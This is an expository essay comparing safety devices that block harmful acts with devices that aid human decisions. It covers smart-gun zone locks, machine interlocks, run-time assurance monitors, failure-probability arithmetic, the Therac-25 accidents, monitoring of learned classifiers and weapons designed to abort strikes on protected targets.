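# Safety devices that block harmful actions, compared with devices that improve human decisions

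## Blocking an action and improving a decision

Safety devices reduce harm in two ways. Some make a dangerous act impossible. An alcohol interlock, for example, connects a breath tester to a car's ignition and prevents the car from starting if the driver fails the test. Others, such as seat-belt chimes, give people a warning or better information and let them decide what to do. Factories, hospitals, carmakers and weapon designers have to choose between the two, and people often disagree about the choice even when they agree about the danger.

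One gun design, which exists only on paper, can both warn the user and block a shot. *Wireless-Delimited Secure Zones with Encrypted Attribute-Based Broadcast for Safe Firearms* (Portnoi and Shen, 2014) describes a firearm with sensors, a small onboard computer and a motorised safety lock. Software or a PIN panel switches it between three modes. In Off, the gun works as a purely mechanical device. In Advisory Mode, when the computer detects signs of unsafe use, the grip vibrates and a light comes on near the user's line of sight, but the gun can still fire. In Full Lock, the same warnings appear and the lock engages, so the gun cannot fire.

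The computer would use information about the immediate scene and the place. For the scene, it has a microphone to pick up screams or shouted commands, a forward camera to help detect invalid targets, pressure sensors to recognise the owner's grip, and accelerometers to detect shaking that no proper handling would produce. It also has a radio to receive the policy for the place. The manager of a courthouse or shopping mall broadcasts this policy in encrypted form, and every gun carries a secret key that encodes where its owner may use it. A court guard's key might cover courts and shooting ranges, while a hunter's might cover open hunting land and shooting ranges. The policy is a function $f$ over such attributes, and a gun with attribute set $A$ can decrypt the broadcast only if $f(A) = 1$. If decryption succeeds, the gun may operate there. Otherwise, the warnings go off and, in Full Lock,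 the gun locks. Portnoi and Shen's own experiments began with the key system and simulations of users in radio range, and did not come close to a working gun.

In Full Lock this gun is a *blocking device*, which prevents an act judged harmful and puts no other act in its place. In Advisory Mode it is a *decision aid*, which informs, warns or recommends so that a person decides better, and leaves the act to that person. The gun senses and judges in the same way in both modes, but Full Lock sends the verdict to the trigger, while Advisory Mode sends it to the user through touch and sight. A more ambitious related device would be a gun whose AI prevents it from firing at a protected target.

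Portnoi and Shen included Advisory Mode because people could try it in the short term, not because they thought warnings work better than locking. They wrote that society and the law must first agree to let guns lock themselves, and that guns that never lock would have an unfair advantage over guns that do.

The labels *interdictive* (for blocking) and *compensatory* (for decision aids) mark the same contrast. Webster's 1828 American dictionary defines *interdictive* as "having the power to prohibit". A compensatory device makes up for a lapse in the user's attention, memory or knowledge. Neither word is an established term for safety devices. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) reviewed the literature of several industries and found no terminology common to them all. The closest match in that review is the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between *functional* barriers, which set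 a precondition that the system or the user must meet before going further, and *symbolic* barriers, such as signs, which mark a limit that people may disregard. The better-known distinction between hard and soft defences is a different one, because it separates physical defences from non-physical ones, and a physical device such as a warning lamp may not block anything.

OHS Online's *Can't Rather Than Don't Makes Injuries Impossible* (2024) revisits Edwin Norwood's 1931 book on Ford. Norwood argued that warning signs prevented few accidents and served mainly as evidence for the defendant in lawsuits. He wanted to replace signs that read "Don't" with devices that meant "Can't" because they physically prevented the dangerous action. One example was a guard that kept sewing-machine operators' fingers out from under the needle.

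### The parts of a blocking device

In a scheme that Sklet reproduces, an active safety barrier consists of a sensor, a decision process and an action. Comparing barriers with advice requires slightly finer distinctions, which the alcohol interlock illustrates. An interlock lets a machine act only while a stated condition holds. Here, the *condition* is the alcohol in the driver's breath, and the *rule* is a threshold. The *actuator* is the part that keeps the engine from starting. The *default state*, which applies when there is no valid reading, is that the car stays off. An *override* is any way to lift the block or to proceed despite a warning.

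The gun's default state and its override both raise problems. The zone procedure gives the same result, stop and alert the user, whether the owner lacks the right attributes, the key has expired or the broadcast is invalid. In Full Lock, a lapsed registration would therefore presumably disable a guard's gun just as a forbidden zone would. When a *fail-safe* device develops a fault, the system is left in its less dangerous state, but it is not obvious which state that is for a gun, because a locked gun protects bystanders and endangers an officer under attack. The gun also already has an override, since anyone who can switch it to Off can lift the block.

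Some blocks need no electronics. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the first chapter of a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of the 3.5-inch diskette, which fits into its drive in only one orientation. The shape both reveals a wrong orientation and prevents insertion, and the user needs no training. The chapter separates these into a "setting function", which distinguishes safe conditions from unsafe ones, and a "control function", which responds. A decision aid can therefore differ from a block only in its control function.

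The chapter also notes that a rule can prevent an error only if its designer knows the correct intention well before the act. Blocking therefore works better on what the psychologist Donald Norman called slips, where a person intends the right action but does another, than on mistakes, where a person deliberates and forms the wrong intention. A connector that fits only one port stops a nurse from attaching the wrong line, but it does not stop a doctor from ordering the wrong drug. *Risk plus barriers = safety?* describes barriers of every kind as a reactive approach that is necessary but cannot guarantee safety alone.

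### Four outcomes

A block sorts attempted acts into those it stops and those it lets through, and it will get some of them wrong.

| | Harmful act | Legitimate act |
|---|---|---|
| **Device blocks** | Harm stopped | False block |
| **Device does not block** | Missed harm | Legitimate act allowed |

The court guard with the expired key is an example of a false block. Missed harm occurs when an attacker's gun is set to Off, or when an attacker shoots where no transmitter is installed and the sensors detect nothing. How often each result occurs depends on the accuracy of the sensing and on the *base rate*, the share of attempted acts that are harmful. If nearly every attempt is legitimate, even a device that rarely errs can block more legitimate acts than harmful ones.

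With a decision aid, a person decides whether to go ahead after a warning. A correct warning prevents harm, and a false one stops a legitimate act, only if the person heeds it. The *heeding rate* is the share of warnings after which the person does not go ahead. If this rate were half and people heeded warnings at random, advice would prevent half the harm that a block with the same sensors prevents, and would stop half as many legitimate acts. The case for advice depends on people heeding correct warnings more often than false ones.

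### From information to a hard stop

Several designs lie between a note on a screen and a locked trigger.

| Step | What a person needs in order to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nothing | A display of the current speed limit |
| Warning | Nothing, or a simple acknowledgement | A vibrating grip |
| Soft stop | A confirmation or a reason | An order form that asks why the patient needs a scan |
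| Overridable block | A deliberate step that lifts the block | A speed limiter that the driver can override |
| Hard stop | Another person's agreement, if there is any way at all | A gun in Full Lock, for a user without the PIN |

The same product can come in versions that restrict the user to different degrees. Intelligent speed adaptation usually combines satellite positioning with a digital map of speed limits. Carsten lists three versions in *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*. The advisory version warns a driver who is speeding, the voluntary version holds the speed down unless the driver deliberately overrides it, and the mandatory version makes speeding impossible.

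Hospitals use the terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently when describing their ordering software. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, which reviews software meant to discourage needless scans, a hard stop is meant to prevent the order, while a soft stop lets the physician continue after giving a reason. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, also use "hard stop" for some blocks that lift once the user has consulted a pharmacist or a specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, so ticking a box could be enough. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* addresses the same ambiguity by dividing the term into interruptive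 alerts and restrictive hard stops.

The definition matters for reading the evidence, because a hospital may report that its hard stops worked when its doctors could click past them. The strict definition, under which a hard stop is a block that the person acting cannot lift alone, is the useful one for a comparison with advice. A block that can only be lifted by calling the pharmacist meets this definition, but one that the doctor can lift by ticking a box does not.

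The economic review also found three studies of "restriction of choice", in which the software no longer offered a certain order or test. Laboratory tests and spending fell in all three. The doctor is never refused, because the option is no longer on the list.

*What Is Mistake-Proofing?* ranks forced control above shutdown, shutdown above warnings, and warnings above sensory alerts, on the grounds that the strongest devices demand the least attention and discretion from users. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* likewise puts interlocks among the stronger actions, checklists among the intermediate ones, and double checks among the weaker. Practice looks more mixed. Of the 150 health care devices in AHRQ's *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, 71 forced the correct act or shut the process down and 79 only warned or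 alerted, though the collection was not a statistical sample.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), by contrast, is a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. For a risky step, it compares responses ranging from allowing the step to warning, requesting approval and blocking, and it favours the least disruptive one that prevents the harm. If requesting approval is as safe as blocking, then blocking loses useful work without preventing more harm. Both approaches recommend blocking when nothing weaker is reliable. They differ when a warning might be enough but nobody can be sure in advance.

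### Emergency stops and automation

An emergency stop halts a process that is already running. Someone has to notice the danger and press the button, the machine stops as fast as it can, and work resumes only after a restart. A blocking device stops a single attempted action before it happens and need not disturb anything else. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses brake assistants in trucks to illustrate the problem with a crude off switch. When a car joins the highway close in front of a truck, the assistant can brake against the driver's wishes. Some drivers switch it off in such situations and occasionally forget to switch it on again, so they can lose its protection for much longer than the situation lasts. The paper proposes limited interventions instead, after which the normal process resumes at once.

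Full automation goes further than a block, because the machine selects the action. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) expresses a similar difference in symbols. With "passive suggestions", the driver alone determines the car's acceleration, $a = a_h$. With "active control", the assistance system adds a bounded correction, $a = a_h + a_{\text{ADAS}}$, so the car may do something the driver never chose. Steering works the same way. In this notation, a pure block would either pass $a_h$ through or withhold it. Anti-lock brakes belong with automation, because they turn stamping on the pedal in an emergency, which used to be an error, into the correct technique.

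Decision aids can also move toward automation. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes levels of support ranging from summarising data to preselecting the action the system rates best. If a person accepts every preselected action, the system is effectively making the decisions.

### Block, advise, or block with an override

Designers and regulators can deal with a dangerous act in three broad ways. They can block it outright, on the view that a hurried or angry person is a poor last safeguard. They can advise the person, on the view that he or she knows things that no sensor picks up. Or they can block the act but provide an override, hoping that the extra step deters careless people without stopping people who have a good reason. The choice depends mostly on the stakes, how accurately the device detects harm, and whether people accept it.

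The stakes depend partly on *reversibility*, meaning whether someone can undo the outcome and how much time, effort or money that takes. A gunshot can't be undone, but deleted e-mail goes to a trash folder, so blocking deletion would gain little. Blocking an action wrongly can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of prescribing software, cites a near hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

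The same review repeats a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. That figure alone doesn't show whether hard stops would have been better. If most of the alerts were sound, the overrides let a great deal of harm through. But the review cites evidence that many were irrelevant, and if most were, the clinicians were right to override them and hard stops would have obstructed sound prescriptions. A block also obstructs fewer harmless actions when it applies only to people who are likely to do harm. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that several US states have passed laws requiring speed limiters for repeat offenders. The Illinois law covers drivers who commit two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). Dangerous speeding is presumably much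 more common among those drivers than among drivers in general.

Drivers may be less willing to accept the more effective systems. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports that mandatory speed assistance that intervenes has the largest effect and advisory assistance the smallest. The German Road Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2018) also describes intervening systems as the most effective against accidents, but adds that users would accept them considerably less. It reports that discussion in Europe has shifted from systems that drivers cannot bypass to systems that they can.

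## How a blocking device is built and how it fails

Engineers have built blocking devices from metal pins, switches and relays, and software that predicts where a vehicle is heading. The more a device has to evaluate, the more ways it can be wrong, and the harder it is to estimate how often it will be.

### Connectors that fit only the right gas

A patient who gets nitrous oxide from a hose that should carry oxygen can die. Many Japanese hospitals guard against this with wall outlets whose holes match only one kind of hose. The oxygen hose has pins at 180°, the nitrous oxide hose has pins at 135°, and neither fits the other's socket. The shape serves as condition, rule and actuator. It needs no power supply and has no threshold that someone could set wrongly.

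A blocking device can still fail. *Failure of a "foolproof" pin-index medical pipeline system* (Ishimura, Ikuta and Yamamoto, 2016) describes a case at a hospital in Kumamoto. The manufacturer had cast a universal metal base with indentations for several kinds of hose, then covered each socket with a plastic guide that admitted only one kind. Three ridges, each 0.3 mm high, held the guide in place. Eight months after the operating room was built, an anaesthetist noticed during a morning check that the guide over an oxygen socket was missing. Nobody had seen it come off, and the bare socket accepted different kinds of hose. Engineers later found that a pull of about 29 newtons, roughly the weight of three kilograms, could dislodge such a guide.

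The manufacturer had tested durability by connecting and disconnecting hoses 10,000 times, and the national standard also required it to try the wrong hoses. Neither test covered a missing guide. Without the guide, any hose could be connected and only the colour coding and signs remained, so the outlet had in effect turned from a blocking device into a decision aid. The manufacturer agreed to hold the guide more firmly and to make the metal base specific to one gas, so that the wrong hose does not fit even if the guide is lost.

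Incompatible connectors also take a long time to introduce, and they do little good while the old connectors remain in use. Luer fittings, the small conical connectors on many medical tubes, allowed staff to attach a feeding set to a vein. *Nasogastric/nasoenteric tube-related adverse events* describes international standards that make feeding and intravenous connectors incompatible. Doctors had documented problems with Luer connections in 1968, but according to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, medicine was still far from a consistent changeover 50 years later.

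### Interlocks that wait for a condition

A trapped-key system forces people to do things in a safe order. A worker who wants to enter a machine enclosure first turns off the power, which releases a key from the breaker and locks the breaker open. That key unlocks the gate, and the gate's lock holds the key until someone closes the gate. In some versions, the gate lock also releases a personal key, which the worker carries inside. While the worker has that key, nobody can close the gate, free the first key and restore power. The system works only if there are no duplicate keys.

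A guard switch does a similar job, but the worker does not have to carry anything. When someone opens the guard over a machine's moving parts, the movement forces open two electrical contacts. Each contact is in its own circuit to a safety relay, which enables the motor drive only while both circuits are closed. Once either circuit opens, the drive stops supplying the current that produces torque. The motor then coasts to a halt, so machines with heavy blades also need a lock that keeps the guard shut until the blades stop. After the guard is closed, someone must press a reset button before the machine can restart.

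This circuit is fail-safe against the most common faults. Current flows only while the guard is closed, so a cut wire or lost power stops the machine, just as opening the guard does. The dangerous fault is a contact that welds shut. If that happens, the second contact can still stop the machine, which is called *redundancy*. The second contact also allows a *self-test*, in which the relay prevents a restart if only one contact opens. But if both switches are mounted on the same bracket, one loose screw can disable them both. Workers also bypass guards deliberately, and better wiring can make this harder but can't prevent it entirely.

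### Monitors that veto a command

A guard switch reacts to one simple fact, but whether a command to a moving vehicle is dangerous depends on speed, position and what happens next. *Run-time assurance* deals with this by placing a filter between the main controller and the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a function that takes the machine's state $x$ and the desired command $u_{\text{des}}$, and returns the command $u_{\text{act}}$ that the machine carries out. The filter passes on a safe command unchanged and alters an unsafe one, ideally as little as possible.

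Engineers need to verify only the filter, so the main controller can be a pilot or a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. They also don't have to repeat the work when the main controller changes. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from the complex controller to a simple, verified one when the machine gets close to an unsafe region. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller handles a wide range of conditions efficiently, while a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

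The monitor must also act early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, but no command can save it. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the safety constraint now from the smaller *safe set*, from which the machine can go on satisfying it. Suppose the wall is at position zero, the car is at $x_1 < 0$ and approaches at speed $x_2$, and the strongest braking is one unit. The car needs a distance of $x_2^2/2$ to stop, so it is safe only if

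$$x_2 \le \sqrt{-2x_1}.$$

With two units of distance left, the highest safe speed is two. A monitor that intervenes only after the car exceeds that speed is too late, and one that intervenes well before the car reaches it will block some harmless driving.

For complicated machines, engineers often can't calculate the safe set in advance. Instead, the computer can repeatedly simulate a recovery manoeuvre from the present state and intervene just before the manoeuvre would no longer work. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way. When the predicted recovery path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

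In May 2016 Auto GCAS saved an F-16 student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

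### When stopping is not safe

A machine press or a radiation beam is safe when stopped, so the device only has to withhold the dangerous command. A fixed-wing aircraft can't safely stop in flight because it needs forward speed to stay up. Designers instead use a loiter circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. Steering the vehicle into either one is automation rather than a pure block.

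The lack of a safe stop also changes what fail-safe means. A fault in the relay behind a machine guard should stop the machine. If a system that supports Auto GCAS fails, Auto GCAS must *not* act, and the pilot flies without its protection, because a faulty navigation unit might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". A ground vehicle can usually stop, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

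### How often a block fails when someone needs it

A safety valve may seize in January and show no sign of it until the pressure rises in November. Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*. Built-in diagnostics can reveal some faults at once, but others surface only during a periodic *proof test* or an emergency. Engineers usually measure a device's reliability by its average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when someone needs it.

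Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it from the rate $\lambda$ at which such failures occur. If failures arrive at random and the rate is low, the chance that a single channel has failed by time $t$ is about $\lambda t$. Averaging over a test interval $\tau$ gives

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

If a device develops hidden failures at a rate of one in a million per hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing when needed is 0.0044. It fails on about one demand in 230, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 230. It is out of action for an average of 38 hours a year without anyone knowing.

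Now add a second channel, either of which can stop the danger alone. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time $t$ is about $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average is $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or 0.000026. That would be a risk reduction of 39,000. But real channels share causes of failure: a flood, a bad batch of parts, a technician who miscalibrates both on the same afternoon. The standard model assigns a fraction $\beta$ of failures to such *common causes*, so that

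$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

With $\beta = 10\%$, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second 0.00044. The total is 0.00046, a risk reduction factor of about 2,200, and common causes account for 95% of that total. A third identical channel would hardly change the result, because it would leave the second term unchanged. Money is better spent on making the channels different, with separate power supplies, separate cables and sensors that work on different principles. The device also needs to be separate from the process it guards, because the calculated figure is worthless if one failed sensor both causes the danger and prevents the device from detecting it.

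IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these figures into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation by an industry group, gives the following ranges for devices that rarely have to act. The last column shows where each of the three results above falls.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction | Worked example |
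|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | One channel |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Two channels with 10% common causes |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Two fully independent channels |

An engineer who ignored common causes would rate the pair one level too high. A low PFD also isn't enough to qualify for a level, because the standard sets requirements for design and development too. For devices that must act often, such as a guard that workers open all day, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD.

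The association also calculates the risk reduction for a system that shuts two valves when at least two of three pressure sensors give a dangerous reading. The first result is 777. The valves contribute about four-fifths of the failure probability, and the computer that makes the decision contributes less than a five-hundredth. With the equipment unchanged, adjusting the assumed common-cause factors lowers the risk reduction to 717, and then allowing for imperfect tests lowers it to 295. For example, a yearly valve test that omits a leak check reveals only 85% of dangerous faults.

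A blocking device also gives no protection while it is shut down for repair. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a device with two independent channels. Whenever engineers find a fault, they take both channels out of service for a month while the plant keeps running. This adds about 0.0015 to the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), more than fifty times as much as undetected failures add.

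### The Therac-25

These calculations cover parts that break, but the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had a different problem. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it produced X-rays, which required a beam current about a hundred times as high, a target in the beam to turn the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter to even them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at almost full strength.

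Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 from accelerators that could run without a computer. Both machines kept the hardware interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the machine. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25. Three microswitches reported the turntable's position, and software checked it. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly from Therac-6 routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without justification.

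The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, probably received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", after each pause until the fifth, when the machine shut down fully. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

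AECL blamed a microswitch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed how the machine read the switches and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant for the clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, and Canadian regulators asked for one, but AECL did not install one. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, hospital staff looked for other causes, partly because they believed AECL's figure.

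The accidents in Tyler, Texas, exposed a software fault. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the slip, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The computer took about that long to set its magnets and, after an early check, missed any edits made during that time. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed P. The video link was off and the intercom did not work. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again, and he died five months later. In April the same sequence of keys overdosed a second man, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce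 the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. A man prescribed 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose.

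The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed people in Tyler, where the machine had no hardware interlock. At the University of Chicago, students who made unusual edits kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, and nobody knew why until a physicist traced the pattern to the Tyler bug. The error was only a nuisance there because the interlock's independent circuits had kept the beam off each time.

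Other protections had failed in the dangerous direction too. The intense beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they gave low readings. The machine stopped when it detected something wrong, but operators could clear most of these stops by pressing a single key. The stops were so frequent, up to 40 on some days at one clinic, that operators pressed the key out of habit.

In February 1987 US and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise clinics against routine use of the Therac-25. The final repairs included a hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse, an independent turntable sensor and a turntable interlock. Operators also had to re-enter the whole treatment after a dose-related stop. Leveson and Turner faulted AECL's management, its software practices and its unrealistic risk estimates as well as the missing interlocks. They wrote that fixing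 the known bugs was not enough because there "is always another software bug." They advised engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and to design systems so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe.

### Why the arithmetic does not fit a learned classifier

In its figure of $10^{-11}$, AECL treated a program like a part that might break at any moment. But the Tyler bug was in the program from the start, and certain keystrokes at a certain speed triggered it. A learned classifier, such as a neural network that decides whether a camera image shows a person, also has faults from the start that certain inputs trigger, and nobody can find them by reading the code. The failure rate $\lambda$ has no clear meaning for such a classifier, and a yearly proof test doesn't help much. If the network hasn't changed, it gives the same answers to the same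 test images as last year, so the test shows only that the hardware still works.

What matters is which inputs the classifier meets when it has to act. If $c$ stands for a type of situation, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{demand})\,P(\text{miss} \mid c).$$

Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in fog. If 1% of dangerous encounters happen in fog, it misses about 2 in 1,000 overall. If the share rises to 20%, the same detector misses about 21 in 1,000. Dangerous encounters may well be most common in fog.

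Fog also makes redundancy less effective. If two such detectors err independently within each kind of weather and fog is present in 1% of cases, multiplying their average miss rates gives about 4 joint misses in a million. The true figure is about 101 in a million, because both do badly in fog. Detectors trained on the same pictures would probably share even more misses.

One response is to monitor the classifier. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They run three monitors in series. Before the network sees an image, one monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. Another checks whether image properties such as brightness and saturation resemble those of the training data. After the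 network has run, the last monitor compares the network's internal activity with the patterns that accompanied correct detections in training.

Each monitor catches problems that the others miss. To test this, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to 2,212 test images but left the flight data unchanged, so the position check could not detect the corruption. The boundaries are also hard to set. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images fell within the approach range that the designers had specified. And the network can fail on images that look familiar, so a monitor that flags only unfamiliar images will miss those errors.

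A monitor can be measured by three shares of the test images: its *safety gain* (dangerous images it rejects), its *residual hazard* (dangerous images it accepts) and its *availability cost* (safe images it rejects). These correspond to harm stopped, harm missed and false blocks. They are more useful here than a probability of failure on demand (PFD), but the measured values hold only for images like those in the test.

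Work from the rest of 2026 has not closed this gap. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors usually report whether a constraint has been violated, without a confidence figure for the probability of failure, and that the system's current context may be uncertain. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents learned monitors that are guaranteed to converge to an ideal monitor and that outperformed the alternatives in its experiments. However, that guarantee is about learning and doesn't give a failure rate for future traffic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even a formally correct monitor relies on something earlier in the process to turn the physical scene into events it can check, such as "person ahead", and if that translation is wrong, the monitor's verdict is wrong too. *Towards Trustworthy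 Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds stale data, wrong thresholds and too many alerts to the ways a monitor can fail, and recommends that designers specify in advance what happens when it does. Guardrails on AI agents have much of the same problem when they rely on learned classifiers.

Another response is to use no machine learning in the component that can block an action. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, checks a learned obstacle detector against a classical algorithm that uses laser range measurements. At distance $x$, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle of height $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives the car a maximum speed at which it can still stop in time. The guarantee doesn't cover shorter obstacles, and it applies only to detecting an obstacle, not identifying it. The design can also brake needlessly,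 since its only response is a full stop.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce those unnecessary stops. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer tells it which constraint the action violated, and the learned system gets one chance to propose another. If the second proposal also fails the check, the safety layer uses its own action. Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe, provided that the check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe action always exists.

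The safety layer can also use one learned output, the position of the lane, although safety standards normally prohibit this. It can do so when the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. This keeps an error in one from spreading directly to the other, but both may still read the same sensors, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

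## The case for blocking plainly wrong acts: weapons that refuse to fire

Some researchers want to connect a learned classifier to a weapon's trigger, even though nobody can say in advance how often it will miss a person in fog. They argue that a few acts are so plainly wrong, and so grave, that nobody needs the ability to commit them. No soldier has a good reason to bomb a working hospital or shoot a prisoner. In their view, if a device can recognise such an act, it should make the act impossible and leave every other decision to the person.

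Much of the argument depends on the last condition. If a device can only withhold fire, any harmful shot it fails to block would have been fired without it too. Wrongly blocking a shot can still lead to a death, but the device can't start an attack or choose a victim.

### Weapons that abort a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call their version "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. Their examples include a guided bomb falling towards a railway bridge as an unexpected passenger train crosses it, and a missile heading for a Red Cross building. Advanced weapons already carry a seeker, the sensor that guides them to the target. Galliott and Scholz ask why the seeker could not also identify a red cross and abort the strike.

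In Galliott and Scholz's design, people choose the target and send its details to the weapon. The weapon checks the target area for protected symbols, protected places such as hospitals and schools, signs of surrender (including radio beacons), and people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight. If it unexpectedly detects one of these, it drops the order and follows a "failsafe specification". Galliott and Scholz don't say what the failsafe should be. That omission matters because a missile in flight can't stop and has to come down somewhere.

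They contrast this with the ethical governor, a prototype that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues built at Georgia Tech for autonomous military robots. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and it holds two sets of rules. Prohibitions $F_1,\dots,F_m$ come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Obligations $O_1,\dots,O_n$ come from the rules of engagement and state when the robot must attack. The governor permits lethal force only if

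$$\neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n),$$

that is, if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. MinAI keeps only the first half, with a much shorter list. The governor also goes on to a further step. It searches through weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least carnage, and checks the expected damage against a table of what is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity.

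Arkin's team ran the governor in simulated drone missions. In one, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller proposed an attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. A MinAI weapon with the cemetery on its map could do the same. In another mission, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and the rules of engagement required one. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and selected one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi.

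Galliott and Scholz want to keep machines out of decisions like that one. They argue that software that weighs competing interests has more ways to introduce a fatal error, and that a narrow block leaves the moral choice closer to a human. They accept that a fuller system might do good in some circumstances, but they don't think anyone has a duty to build it.

The simulations tested only the governor's logic. Arkin's team assumed that the robot could tell combatants from civilians well enough, and made up the figures for weapon effects and acceptable damage. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback on whether the US Defense Department meant to use the system.

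MinAI avoids the weighing problem but not the recognition problem. Scholz and Galliott write, in a conference version of the argument in *AI in Weapons*, that the constraints may be "hard rather than soft coded", so that the weapon has far less to interpret. That is right for a stored list of hospital coordinates. Engineers can also hard-code the rule "abort if there is a red cross", but finding a painted cross in an image of a roof takes a neural network, which is difficult to test. A person trying to surrender is even harder to recognise. Scholz and Galliott grant that these recognition tasks range from easy to difficult, and they expect them to get easier.

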